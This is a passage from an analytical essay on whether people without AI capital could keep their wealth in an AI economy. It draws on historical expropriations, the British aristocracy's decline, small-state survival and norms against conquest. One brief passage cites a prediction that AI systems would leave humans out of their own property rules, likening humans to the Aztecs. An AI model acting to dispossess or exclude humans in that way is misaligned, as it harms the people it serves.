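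The shareholder is therefore safer, but only because her shares are the same as everyone else's. If the companies gave non-owners a separate class of "citizen shares", they could dilute that class without reducing the owners' wealth, and she would be little safer than the woman waiting for her monthly payment.

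## Checking what happened to the wealth of groups that lost power

A non-owner who wants to judge whether the owners would leave her 600 alone can look at groups that lost power while they still had property. But she can find examples for any answer, such as the Russian nobility if she is pessimistic or English dukes if she is optimistic. She can guard against this by asking the same questions about every group: how it lost power, what it owned, how much others took, in what legal form, with what compensation and after how long. She can also include groups that kept most of what they had.

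### Nine groups compared

The figures below are rounded, and historians dispute some of them.

| Group | How it lost power | Main property | What others took | Legal form and compensation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English monasteries | Henry VIII replaced the pope as head of the church, 1534 | Perhaps a quarter of England's land | Nearly all | Acts of Parliament and forced surrenders; pensions for most monks | 2 to 7 years |
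| Cherokee nation | No European ally after 1815 | About 7 million acres in the south-east | All of its eastern land | Treaty signed by a minority; $5 million and land further west | About 20 years |
| Samurai | New imperial government, 1868 | Hereditary stipends | Much of the stipends' value | Compulsory exchange for bonds | 8 years |
| Russian nobility | Revolution, 1917 | Over 40 million hectares | All | Decree; nothing | 8 months |
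| Japanese landlords | Defeat and American occupation, 1945 | Nearly half of all farmland, let to tenants | About four-fifths of the let land | Compulsory purchase; bonds that inflation ruined | 1 to 5 years |
| Indian princes | States merged into India, 1947–49 | State revenues, palaces, later allowances | Revenues at once, allowances later | Agreements, then a constitutional amendment; allowances until 1971 | Over 20 years |
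| Ugandan Asians | End of British protection, 1962 | Much of the country's trade and industry | Nearly all | Decrees; some property returned later | 10 years |
| British aristocracy | Wider suffrage; House of Lords lost its veto, 1911 | With the gentry, most of the country's land | No general seizure; heavy death duties | Ordinary taxation | A decade or more |
| White South Africans | First democratic election, 1994 | Most commercial farmland and financial wealth | Roughly a tenth of farmland by the late 2010s | Mostly purchase at or near market price | Still largely intact |

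In every case, the people who took property could cite an act, a treaty or a decree. The rule of law that Barnett relies on therefore gives little protection to a group once others can change the law without its consent.

### Taking nearly everything

When Henry VIII broke with the pope, the monasteries lost the one outside authority with a strong interest in defending them. Royal officials then surveyed the church's income, so the king knew what each monastery was worth. An act of 1536 closed those with incomes under £200 a year. The larger ones surrendered over the next four years, some after the government had executed abbots who resisted. Henry needed money for war, and by his death in 1547 the crown had sold or given away about two-thirds of the monastic land.

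Those sales made the seizure permanent. Mary I restored the pope's authority in the 1550s, but the buyers, many of them Catholic like her, kept their estates. If secure property is a coordination point, as Assadi argues, people soon coordinated on respecting the new owners' claims, which did not help the previous owners.

The Cherokee had done most of what a weaker group can do to fit into a stronger group's legal system. They had farms, a written constitution and treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on their land, but nobody enforced the ruling. Georgia distributed the land by lottery, and a small faction signed a treaty giving up the nation's eastern territory. The cash payment came to about 70 cents an acre, compared with the federal minimum price of $1.25 for public land. Soldiers then removed about 16,000 people, of whom perhaps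 4,000 died.

Ugandan Asians made up about 1% of the population. They had never governed the country, but British rule had protected their businesses. In August 1972 the dictator Idi Amin gave them ninety days to leave, and about 50,000 left with almost nothing. His government handed out more than 5,600 firms, farms and estates, many of them to soldiers and officials who could not run them. Unusually, a later government returned thousands of properties, but by then the owners had spent about twenty years elsewhere.

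In Russia, peasants were already occupying estates in the summer of 1917, and the Bolsheviks' decree that autumn abolished landlords' ownership without compensation. The Japanese government did compensate landlords, but it fixed the price at 1945 levels and paid in bonds just as inflation took off. If prices rise fifty-fold before an owner can spend a fixed payment, it buys only 2% of what it would have bought originally.

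### Promises that lasted for a while

Japan's samurai had experienced something similar seventy years earlier. Their stipends took about a third of the new government's revenue, and in 1876 it exchanged them for bonds worth some 174 million yen, spread over about 310,000 people. Former lords received enough to invest in banks and railways, but an ordinary samurai received bonds worth around 400 yen. These paid about 30 yen a year, and inflation soon reduced the value of that income. The men who imposed the exchange were mostly samurai themselves, but this shared background did not protect the others, some of whom rebelled in 1877 and lost.

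The Indian princes had a stronger guarantee. More than 500 of them gave up their states, which covered about two-fifths of the country, and in return were guaranteed tax-free allowances in the constitution. By 1970 these cost about 48 million rupees a year, a tiny part of government spending. Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish the allowances that September but fell less than one vote short of the required two-thirds in the upper house. It then tried a presidential order, which the Supreme Court struck down. After winning a large majority in 1971, Gandhi amended the constitution to end the payments.

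The guarantee lasted more than twenty years, until the other side had the votes to change it. Most princes kept their palaces and private fortunes. A promise of a permanent public income would face the same commitment problem.

### What Barnett and Millidge take from the aristocracy

Barnett argues that aristocrats could lose their dominance without becoming worse off, because economic growth is not zero-sum. He adds that industrialisation made most other people better off.

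The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the same history to argue that owning capital would not keep humans in control of an AI economy. When the industrial age began, landowners owned the main form of capital and controlled politics, but they lost their dominance within one or two centuries.

One of his reasons is that capital changed form. A landowner who understood farms did not necessarily understand railways or steel mills, and most of the growth went to new firms that people with old wealth found hard to buy into. Landlords also could not charge industrialists everything a site was worth to them, because they did not know how productive a factory there would be. The industrialists kept the difference and reinvested it. Finally, people who run a business know far more about it than its shareholders do, so shareholders may lose control long before they lose their shares.

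Millidge says that even a 1% leak to newcomers in each round of growth would eventually dilute the old owners. This is true, but the size of the leak matters a great deal. Suppose old owners start with everything, and each time the economy doubles, they lose a fraction of the gains they would have received in proportion to their holdings:

share after each doubling = old share × (1 − leak ÷ 2)

A hundredfold expansion takes about 6.6 doublings. With a leak of 1%, the old owners still hold 97% of the wealth afterward. With a leak of 50%, which is closer to what Millidge thinks happens in real economies, they hold about 15% but are about fifteen times richer than at the start. Millidge and Barnett both expect something close to the second result. Millidge accepts that it is probably better to be a minor rich person today than a powerful lord several centuries ago. He and Barnett disagree mainly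 about whether losing control is acceptable.

### What happened to the aristocrats' money and power

David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) is the best-known account of the aristocracy's loss of power. According to a summary of his figures in The New York Review of Books, about 80% of the land in the British Isles belonged to roughly 7,500 families in the 1870s. In 1880 the nobility and gentry supplied 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons, or 60%, but between the world wars landed families supplied barely a tenth. By 1920 more than forty peers were company directors, but promoters had hired most of them to make a business look respectable, which fits Millidge's point about owners and managers.

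Cannadine thought that the aristocracy lost its money too. Cheap American grain cut rents from the late 1870s, and taxes rose steeply. Reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, the historian Lawrence Stone accepted the overall picture but complained that the book contained thousands of individual cases and almost no statistics. He was unsure how far to trust a property magazine's claim that about a quarter of England's land changed hands between around 1910 and 1924. *England Changing Hands* traces a version of this claim to 1921, when the same magazine reported that a quarter of England and Wales, or 6 to 8 million acres, had changed hands in only four years.

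Even if the claim is right, a landowner who sells a farm receives its price, so land sales are better evidence that families were giving up local power than that they were becoming poor. Predictions of ruin have also often been wrong. Thompson (1990), in *English Landed Society in the Twentieth Century*, reports that the 9th Duke of Marlborough wrote to *The Times* in 1919 that new death duties would make it impossible for heirs to carry on. Seventy years later his grandson still lived in Blenheim Palace with 11,500 acres, about half the family's earlier holding, and was among the 200 richest people in Britain.

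Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, supply the statistics that Stone wanted. They found probate records, which give the value of a person's estate at death, for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in that period. They adjusted each estate for changes in prices to see whether peers became poorer, and compared it with national income per person to see whether they fell behind.

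In absolute terms, peers' average wealth fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million after the Second World War, then recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. The recovery was much weaker in relative terms. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), found that estates had returned to Victorian levels in real terms but not in relative terms.

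So Barnett's comparison is only partly right. The average peer stayed within the richest 1% throughout, and the median peer always left more than a million pounds in today's money. But for several decades peers were much poorer than their grandfathers in absolute terms. The figures exaggerate the fall, because they leave out trusts and because rich families began hiding more wealth from the tax authorities after 1920. LSE's *English dynasties hiding 35 per cent of inherited wealth* (2022) reports Neil Cummins's estimate that 35% or more was hidden. If peers hid 35%, the £5 million was really about £7.7 million, still far below £20 million.

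The timing fits Barnett's argument less well. Peers' wealth held up through the farming slump and fell after the First World War. By then Parliament had taken away the Lords' veto, and in 1920 it doubled the top rate of death duty from 20% to 40%. The rate reached 80% around 1950. The peers, who had once written the tax laws, now paid taxes set by others. However, Bond and Morton find that the peers' fortunes closely followed those of other rich people, whose share of national wealth was also collapsing. Two world wars and a mass electorate reduced large fortunes whether or not their owners had sat in the Lords.

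Their results also count against part of Millidge's explanation. Peers' wealth did not follow the price of farmland, which suggests that many families had moved into other assets. They adapted to the new forms of capital better than he supposes, but still lost political control. This strengthens his conclusion, because even owners who invest well may not keep their power.

The same class did worse in Ireland, where tenants had organised against landlords who were mostly Protestant and whom many saw as foreign. The British government lent tenants the money to buy out their landlords, and by 1914 the policy had affected the owners of around 11 million acres, according to The Spectator (1990). Many landlords who remained lost property during the civil war that followed independence.

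### White South Africans after 1994

White South Africans gave up control of the state much faster than the British aristocracy did. They were about a tenth of the population, too few to vote out the post-1994 government, which had good historical reason to resent how they had acquired their land. It aimed to transfer 30% of white-owned farmland within five years but fell far short. In a 2017 government audit, white people still owned 72% of the farmland held by individuals. At the 2011 census, the average white household's income was about six times that of the average black household.

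This restraint is remarkable, but white South Africans bargained for it while they still ran the army and the civil service. The resulting constitution protects property and requires "just and equitable" compensation for expropriation. The new government also needed white South Africans' taxes and skills, as well as the confidence of foreign investors. A non-owner whose work had no value would lack most of those advantages. The settlement may still change, since a law signed in January 2025 allows expropriation without compensation in limited circumstances.

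### Which governments take land

To measure how often governments take property, we need data that include the years and countries in which they took none, not just the well-known cases. Michael Albertus, in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), finds that land redistribution has been more common under dictatorship than under democracy, even though poor voters outnumber landlords in democracies. His doctoral dissertation, *Political regimes and redistribution*, found that governments' seizures of land, banks and natural resources in Latin America were also greatest under autocratic rule.

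Albertus argues that land reform requires rulers whose interests diverge from the landowners' and who face few obstacles. Democracies have legislatures that can withhold money and courts that can overturn a seizure, and landlords are good at using both. A dictator who does not rely on landlords can act at once. The splits Albertus studies have several origins, including ethnic difference and foreign occupation, as in occupied Japan. Some dictators also have a defensive motive, and *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) describes autocratic reforms meant mainly to stop a democratic change.

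By contrast, Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu (2019), in *The political economy of land reform enactments*, coded 372 major land reforms in 165 countries between 1900 and 2010 and found that transitions to democracy made reforms in favour of the poor more likely. The two findings may be compatible, because a reform that passes is not always carried out. Officials and judges in a new democracy can stall a generous law for years.

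Both findings are relevant to the non-owners. If Albertus is right, they should worry most about a government that doesn't depend on them and that no court or second chamber can stop. India's upper house and Supreme Court each saved the princes' allowances once. Together they delayed abolition by little more than a year, but a group that is still organised can do a lot in that time.

### Seizures of foreign firms

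Foreign companies are a useful comparison because they own valuable property in countries where they cannot vote. Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, assembled data on the expropriation of foreign companies from 1929 to 2004. They count a government as expropriating if it nationalises a firm, forces its owners to sell, takes control of it or makes them accept a much worse contract, even if it pays compensation. By this measure, expropriation rose in the 1960s, peaked in the 1970s and then became much rarer, with a smaller rise around the end of the period.

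Between 1960 and 1985, more than 300 governments held power in 79 developing countries, and 28 of them carried out 374 of the 598 recorded acts of expropriation. Most governments that could have seized foreign property on a large scale did not. Mines and oilfields were the most vulnerable, and seizures rose and fell with mineral prices.

Tomz and Wright explain the timing with a model in which a government weighs what it would gain by seizing an investment against the benefits of keeping its word, such as future investment. Suppose a foreign firm is entitled to 30% of a mine's output. If output is 100 in a boom and 10 in a slump, seizing the firm's share brings in 30 in the boom and 3 in the slump. A government that values money about equally in good and bad times will be most tempted in the boom, out of opportunism. One that is desperate in a slump may value the 3 more than it would value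 the 30 in a boom. The link with mineral prices suggests that opportunism is common. This weakens the case for expecting a rapidly growing economy to protect people, since growth also makes their property more worth taking.

The model also explains why some investments are safer from seizure than others. A factory that needs parts and specialists from its foreign owner loses much of its value if the government expels the owner, while a mine whose local staff already know how to run it keeps most of its value. Most non-owners would be like the mine's shareholders, because the machines that generate their income would work just as well without them.

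A World Bank paper, *Sovereign Defaults and Expropriations*, looked at developing countries since the 1970s and found that seizures of property had no systematic relation to economic growth. Seizures were less likely under right-wing governments, and countries that had seized property tended to do it again. Investors may therefore judge the risk of seizure better from a government's past behaviour than from its finances.

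### Whether taking everything is rare and costly

Assadi thinks that total expropriation is rare and usually harms those who carry it out. He points out that the British did not confiscate everything in India, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Neither the Mongols nor the Spanish conquistadors took all the property of the people they conquered.

However, a loss can be severe without being total. That distinction probably mattered little to the Japanese landlords, who kept a fifth of the land they rented out, but it matters in the running case because the gains are so large. A non-owner who lost four-fifths of her 600 would have 120, still twice her old income. She would be worse off than before AI only if she lost more than nine-tenths.

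Assadi's evidence for the costs of seizure is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. By 1921 large-scale industry was producing about a fifth of what it had in 1913, and Lenin gave up the policy. Some of the collapse was due to the First World War and the civil war, though Lenin's decision suggests that he blamed the policy too. He let peasants sell their grain and small traders reopen, but the nobles did not get their estates back, and the Bolsheviks stayed in power for seventy years. A seizure can therefore ruin a country without the rulers or the victims ever reversing it.

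Assadi similarly argues that by breaking its treaties with the Cherokee, Andrew Jackson's government made it harder for other tribes to take American offers seriously, and so worsened the costly Indian Wars. This is plausible, but the settlers who won land in Georgia's lottery did not pay for later wars on the plains, so the expense gave them no reason to hold back. Uganda's economy likewise suffered for years, while the soldiers who had received shops kept the remaining stock.

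Assadi accepts only the British colonisation of Tasmania as a clearly profitable total expropriation. He says the island's people had lost almost all technology after rising seas cut them off, and had no authorities the British could negotiate with.

His account of the Tasmanians is doubtful. The colonial government did negotiate with them. In the early 1830s its envoy, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the survivors to move to an island, partly with promises that the government broke. The Tasmanians also did not die out, and thousands of their descendants live in Tasmania today. If negotiation was possible and the colonists took everything anyway, the case is more worrying than he allows, because being able to make a bargain did not protect people who could not enforce it.

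### Conditions that go with taking and with restraint

Property that is easy to see and hard to move, such as land, mines or the Ugandan Asians' shops, is an obvious target for seizure. But British and South African farms are just as visible, and their owners mostly kept them, so the stronger side must need some further reason or opportunity to take property.

One such reason is that others regard the owners as outsiders. This helped Amin and the settlers in Georgia, and it hurt landlords in Ireland. But owners can also be dispossessed by people of their own nation, as Russian nobles and English monks were, and white South Africans kept their property despite a sharp racial division. In an AI economy, the dividing line might be between people with and without jobs, or between humans and machines.

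Governments short of money have also looked for wealth to seize, as Henry VIII and Japan's new rulers did. But the princes' allowances were too small to matter to India's budget, and the World Bank study found no link between economic growth and seizures of foreign firms. A lack of money seems to affect when a government seizes wealth more than whether it does.

Outside protection also matters. Before the Second World War, according to Tomz and Wright, governments occasionally used force to recover their citizens' foreign businesses, but not to help holders of foreign government bonds. Britain admitted more than half of the Ugandan Asians but could not protect their shops. A non-owner could seek protection from another country or a rival AI owner, if one had the strength and a reason to help.

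New rulers were most likely to show restraint when they needed the old owners or owned the same kind of property. Britain's industrialists did not want Parliament to confiscate estates, since their own factories might be next, and many of them were buying estates themselves. South Africa's government needed farmers who could feed its cities. Bargaining early also helped. White South Africans and the Indian princes got their guarantees while they could still cause trouble, but the monks had nothing left to bargain with by the time the king's officials arrived.

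### Cases that nobody remembers

Historians write less about groups that lost power but kept their wealth, so the well-known cases make seizure look more common than it is. Suppose 100 groups lost power and 20 of them had their wealth seized. If historians write about 90% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80, readers will know of 18 groups that lost their wealth and 8 that kept it. Seizure will seem to follow a loss of power 69% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. The nine groups in the table were chosen to show different outcomes, so they can't be used to estimate how often seizure happens either.

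There is also a bias in the other direction, because a group that loses everything may leave no archive, while dukes leave letters, portraits and probate records. Bond and Morton could not find estates for nearly a quarter of the peers they studied, some of whom may have died with too little to record.

It is better to list every group of a certain kind before finding out what happened to each one. White settler groups in Africa that lost political control at independence or with majority rule are one such kind. In Algeria, most settlers fled within months, and the government nationalised their farms the next year. In Kenya, many sold their land under schemes that Britain helped to pay for. In Namibia and South Africa, most kept their land. In Zimbabwe, they kept most of their land for twenty years after independence in 1980, but the government then seized nearly all of their farms within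 a few years. Anyone who drew up the list in 1999 would have counted Zimbabwe's farmers among the groups that kept their wealth.

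## Checking the comparison with small states

Luxembourg has an army of roughly a thousand soldiers, and its economy is about 1% of the size of its three neighbours' economies combined, a much smaller share than the non-owners' 6% of total income. Yet Luxembourgers are among the richest people in the world, and few of them worry about a French invasion. Singapore, an island city of about six million people between Malaysia and Indonesia, is also rich and safe. If small countries can be rich and safe beside much stronger ones, perhaps people who own no AI can be too.

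Luxembourg has not always been safe, however. Germany invaded it in 1914 and again in 1940, although the European powers had guaranteed its neutrality in 1867. Luxembourg is still tiny beside Germany, so its safety today must come from something other than its own strength. The comparison gives the non-owners reason to expect safety only if the same thing would protect them.

### How often states die

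The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she reports that from 1816 to 1945 a state died about once every three years, although the world had only about a third as many states then as it has now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

Fazal's original study, *State Death in the International System* (2004), used a shorter list of deaths. Knowt's student notes on the article, which have the same title, give the total as 50 deaths among 202 states, 35 of them violent. To count as a state, a country generally needed at least 500,000 people and some form of international recognition. Luxembourg had about half that many people in 1914, so its occupation that year would not count. The figures therefore leave out some of the weakest countries, which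 most resemble the non-owners.

Countries between rivals were in particular danger. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia. Each rival might have been willing to leave such a buffer state alone, but could not trust the others to do the same. This is the commitment problem from Powell's models, with the rivals competing for control of the weak country.

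According to the student notes, a buffer state's yearly risk of violent death was about 2.4 times that of other states. After 1945, the yearly risk for states in general fell to about 6% of its earlier level. If an ordinary state before 1945 had a 0.5% chance of dying violently each year, its chance over fifty years would be 22%. For a buffer state it would be 45%, and for an ordinary state after 1945 only about 1.5%.

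The danger to buffer states may have another explanation. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) considers whether territorial disputes both turn countries into buffers and lead to their destruction.

Fazal also found that a state's power had little to do with whether it survived. This seems to support the harmlessness claim, but it partly reflects her measure, which can count a weak state as surviving even if it does whatever a stronger one wants. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government and left the borders unchanged. A non-owner who kept her 600 but had to obey the owners would be in a similar position.

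### Taking smaller pieces

The fall in state deaths also exaggerates how much conquest has declined. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer whole countries have become rare, but attempts to take parts of them have remained far more common than earlier scholars had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied a large area. Today they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war, preferring places with few people and no soldiers. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's 2026 book draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024.

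Altman calls this tactic the fait accompli and illustrates it with a robber who wants a wallet. The robber can kill the owner, threaten to shoot, or grab the wallet and expect the owner not to make trouble. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* reports an earlier count by Altman that states had made 82 land grabs since 1945 but had gained territory through threats only twice.

He concludes that states have become more reluctant to start wars but no more reluctant to take territory. Similarly, if the owners held back only because they feared a fight, they could still take anything from the non-owners that was too small to fight over. For example, a new charge of 1% a year on non-owners' savings would take about a quarter of those savings in thirty years.

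States have fought over land that was worth very little, so the owners may not leave the non-owners' benefits alone just because they are small. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that the economic or ethnic value of land mostly cannot explain why it is seized. People often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and the paper traces many attempts to officers who hope to advance their careers. An ambitious official in an AI economy might likewise go after the non-owners' benefits to impress a superior, even if the owners as a group gained almost nothing.

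### A rule against conquest

Many scholars attribute the safety of small states to a norm, or shared standard of acceptable behaviour, against changing borders by force. The best-known statement of this view is *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), by the political scientist Mark Zacher. The table below gives Zacher's figures as reprinted in Goettlich's *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (2025), with percentages added in the last column.

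| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that redistributed territory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

Countries kept fighting over land after 1945, but the attacker was much less likely to gain any. Conflicts still redistributed territory about once every five years in 1946–2000, about the same rate as in 1815–1917. But there were far more states in the later period, so the risk to each one fell.

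Zacher thought governments supported the norm mostly out of self-interest. A blog post of reading notes, *Zacher* (2008), quotes him as calling rich countries' fear of another major war "a central source" of the norm. Countries unhappy with their borders had a similar reason to leave them alone. In February 2022 Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations, Martin Kimani, said African states had settled for the borders they inherited because they wanted peace. Altman is more sceptical of the norm's effect. He thinks most of the evidence for it does not hold up against his newer data, and that conquest changed because war declined.

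If the norm does work, it protects weak parties even when they aren't useful. An island that produces nothing anyone wants has the same legal claim to its territory as Germany. Of the explanations, the norm is therefore the most promising for the non-owners, who may have no work to offer. It also resembles Assadi's argument that the other states would leave Alaska alone because taking it would alarm everyone else.

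In Thucydides' account, the people of Melos made this argument in 416 BC, when Athens demanded that their small neutral island submit and pay tribute. They warned that an attack would turn every other neutral city into an enemy. The Athenians replied that they worried more about their own restless subjects, who would take mercy as a sign of weakness. Athens then besieged the island, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. A precedent can therefore give the strong a reason to attack or to hold back, depending on whose reaction they fear most.

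A norm may also protect only some of the weak. Goettlich notes that European states took no colonial territory from one another between 1815 and 1914, while conquering much of Africa and Asia. They respected colonial borders because other Europeans had drawn them, and regarded the people inside as uncivilised. Fazal describes a similar ranking in India, where Britain signed treaties with states such as Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there. Many Indian rulers thought the treaties recognised them as equals, but Britain later conquered them.

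*On Owning Galaxies* makes a similar comparison with international law when it predicts that AI systems would leave humans out of the AIs' own property rules. It likens humans to the Aztecs, who had gold but could not defend it against Spain.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders can benefit too. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes Douglas Lemke's book on groups that have controlled territory since 1810, including ones that other states never recognised. After 1945, death rates seem to have fallen more for these groups than for sovereign states. But these groups at least held territory, which most non-owners would not.

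### Protection in return for deference

Luxembourg is also safer because it belongs to NATO. David Lake's *Regional hierarchy* (2009) argues that powerful states often provide order in return for weaker states' compliance. The weaker state accepts the stronger one's authority over certain matters, such as whom the weaker state can ally with, and keeps control of the rest. Lake calls this arrangement hierarchy, and a state is more subordinate the more matters it gives up.

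Lake reports that subordinate states spend a smaller share of their income on defence, trade more, and are more likely to receive help in a crisis. They are also more likely to follow the dominant state into its wars. The first three findings support part of the claim that a shrinking share is harmless, because countries that give up some influence seem to get safety and prosperity in exchange.

The weak party must offer something, but it need not be much. Nearly all Latin American states followed the United States into the two world wars, and many contributed few resources or none. Their support mattered mainly because it made American leadership look legitimate. Non-owners whose work had no value could perhaps offer an AI owner the same legitimacy. A ruler who faces rivals or elections benefits from public endorsement, but one who faced neither would benefit much less.

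Economic dependence may not bring protection. The course text *Rules and Enforcement* notes that Lake found lower defence spending among countries that depended on the United States for security, but not among those that depended on it economically. One possible reason is that the United States never promised to defend the second group. Similarly, paying a non-owner's income does not commit a company to defending her against anyone else.

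Protection can also change who governs the protected country. Lake's *Indirect Rule* describes how dominant states back an allied group inside a weaker country, and that group then adopts the policies the dominant states prefer. AI owners could do the same by supporting a few leaders among the non-owners. Those leaders would live comfortably and have a good reason to tell everyone else that the arrangement was fair.

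At worst, a protector conquers the state it agreed to protect. In the autumn of 1939, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania signed mutual assistance treaties that let Soviet troops use bases in their territory. Germany and the Soviet Union had already secretly divided the region between them. In June 1940 the Soviet government demanded new governments in the three countries, and resistance was hopeless because Soviet troops were already there. The Soviet Union annexed all three that August.

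The United States refused to recognise the annexation of the Baltic states. This did not free them at the time, but it helped preserve their claim to independence until they regained it in 1991. According to Fazal, about half of the states eliminated by force since 1816 were later restored, and nationalist resistance made this more likely. A country's people usually remain on its land after a conquest and remember that it was theirs. Someone who loses shares in an AI company has no comparable group of people who might later restore them.

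### Rivals who do not want each other to win

A small state may also survive because one great power does not want another to take it. Belgium's neutrality rested on an 1839 treaty that Britain and Prussia had both signed. In August 1914 Germany demanded passage for its army to attack France, and invaded when Belgium refused. Britain then entered the war, partly to honour the treaty and partly to keep Germany from controlling the coast opposite England. Belgium regained its independence in 1918, after four years of occupation in which thousands of its civilians died.

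Kuwait was luckier. Iraq invaded in August 1990 and announced that it had annexed the country, but an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out by the end of February 1991. The war upheld the rule against conquest, but the coalition had other motives. Kuwait held nearly a tenth of the world's known oil, and Saudi Arabia feared that it would be next.

A weak party gets this kind of protection only if it has something others value, which need not be its labour. Belgium was valuable for its location and Kuwait for its oil. Non-owners might be valuable in the same way if they had votes, land or data centres that one AI owner wanted to keep from another. The competition would help them less if they stood between the rivals, as Poland did. An owner who feared that a competitor would soon win the non-owners' support might take away their vote first.

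### Trade and the profits of conquest

Trade gives a strong country another reason to leave a weak one alone, since it can buy what it would otherwise have to seize. Salib and Goldstein wrote *AI Rights for Human Safety*, and one of them has compared humans trading with AI systems to the Asian economies that grew rich by trading with the United States and Europe. South Korea is an encouraging example, but it also has conscription and many American troops. Trade helps only people who have something to sell, and Fazal found that trade alone did not protect weak states in the past. African and Asian countries that had only commercial agreements with Britain or France were more likely to lose their independence than countries with full diplomatic relations.

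Another common explanation is that conquering a modern country is no longer profitable. Singapore's wealth consists largely of skills, contracts and reputation, so an invader might gain little beyond the harbour and office buildings. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, adds that firms in advanced economies now spread production across many countries, which leaves less to capture in any one of them.

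The political scientist Peter Liberman disagreed. He studied five occupations of industrial societies and concluded that conquest pays if the occupier is ruthless enough to suppress resistance. He thought Germany made little from Belgium in the First World War because it was not ruthless enough, whereas the Nazis made a great deal from Western Europe. Brooks replies that this selection of cases is biased, because countries that are easy to conquer also tend to be easy to control, and Liberman could not study countries that were never conquered, such as Britain. Brooks also cites an estimate that the Soviet empire cost up to 3% of Soviet output in 1980.

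This disagreement is about whether people will work for a conqueror. If nobody needs them to work, working slowly or leaving the country won't reduce what the conqueror gains. Low profits from conquest therefore protect Singapore only as long as most of its wealth depends on Singaporeans' work. An AI owner who seized the non-owners' machines would not need the non-owners to run them.

Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, consider wealth that is easy to take, such as oil. A more productive country needs less effort to win a war, but it also gives up more by diverting that effort from other work:

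profit from conquest = value seized − (effort needed × what that effort would earn elsewhere)

Suppose an oilfield is worth 100, and seizing it takes 10 units of effort that could each earn 5 elsewhere, so the profit is 50. If civilian productivity triples but the army becomes only 1.5 times as effective, the attacker needs 6.7 units that could each earn 15, and the profit falls to zero. If the army also becomes three times as effective, the profit is still 50, and if it becomes six times as effective, the profit rises to 75.

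Coe and Markowitz estimate that conquest has become unprofitable for today's most productive countries, because investment since 1950 has mostly gone into civilian rather than military technology. Advanced AI might not follow that pattern, since a system that can manage a warehouse might also manage a police force. Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020), in *Productive Pacifists*, link strong economic motives for conquest to countries that live on income from land. If land and energy limited how fast AI could grow, its owners might develop similar motives.

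### Singapore's insurance

Singapore acts as if none of these protections were enough. It spends about 3% of its output on defence and requires young men to serve for two years in the armed forces or another uniformed service. Its leaders used to compare the country to a poisonous shrimp, which a larger fish could swallow but would regret it. Singapore is not a formal ally of the United States, but it lets American ships and aircraft use its bases, and it also keeps close ties with China.

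Singapore defends international rules even when doing so is awkward, because a country of its size has more to lose from a bad precedent than from annoying a friend. In 1983 it voted at the United Nations to condemn the American invasion of Grenada, and in 2022 it imposed its own sanctions on Russia.

Singapore's armed forces depend on its citizens, who fly the aircraft and crew the ships. Non-owners might be of little use in a force made up mostly of machines. To copy Singapore, they would need their own AI systems, or control of something the owners' systems depended on. They would also have to start early, while they could still afford to and before the owners had a reason to forbid it. Singapore began conscription in 1967, two years after independence, when it was still fairly poor.

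### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In *State Death* (2007), Fazal warned that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. Goettlich wrote in 2025 that the US president had threatened to take over Canada, Gaza, Greenland and the Panama Canal.

Greenland is a hard test because its protector was the country making the threat. It is a self-governing part of Denmark, a NATO member. Just Security points out that the United States acknowledged Danish sovereignty in 1916, 1951 and 2004, and that using force there would destroy NATO from within. Greenlandic officials rejected American sovereignty while welcoming cooperation, according to TRT World Research Centre's *The Greenland Question*. By late January 2026, the two sides were discussing a "framework" agreement. The lawyer Marc Weller warned in Chatham House's *Greenland, Venezuela, Iran* (2026) that the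 agreement would cause lasting legal problems if it relied on "sovereign" American bases.

At that point Denmark had lost no territory, but despite its alliance it had to negotiate with its main protector over its own land. Lake's account of hierarchy makes this drawback easy to overlook.

Earlier that month, American forces had attacked Venezuela and captured its president. Opinio Juris' *Welcome Back to the Rule of Guns and Lawyers* (2026) compares the response of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, with her response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. She had condemned Russia for breaking the law, but after the attack on Venezuela she said that the European Union was monitoring the situation and that any solution must respect international law. Europe depended on American protection, which may explain the milder language. A rule protects the weak less when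 the countries that would have to enforce it fear the one that broke it.

Russia occupied about a fifth of Ukraine at the end of 2025. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warned that other powers might be tempted to start wars of conquest if Russia kept this land, especially if other countries recognised the transfer. Fazal had argued in 2022 that accepting a limited conquest might do more long-term damage to the norm against conquest than rejecting a larger one. Even so, Ukraine had survived as an independent state through almost four years of full-scale war, helped by foreign weapons and its own willingness to fight. Other countries had sent armies to free Kuwait, but they did not do this for Ukraine because Russia has nuclear weapons.

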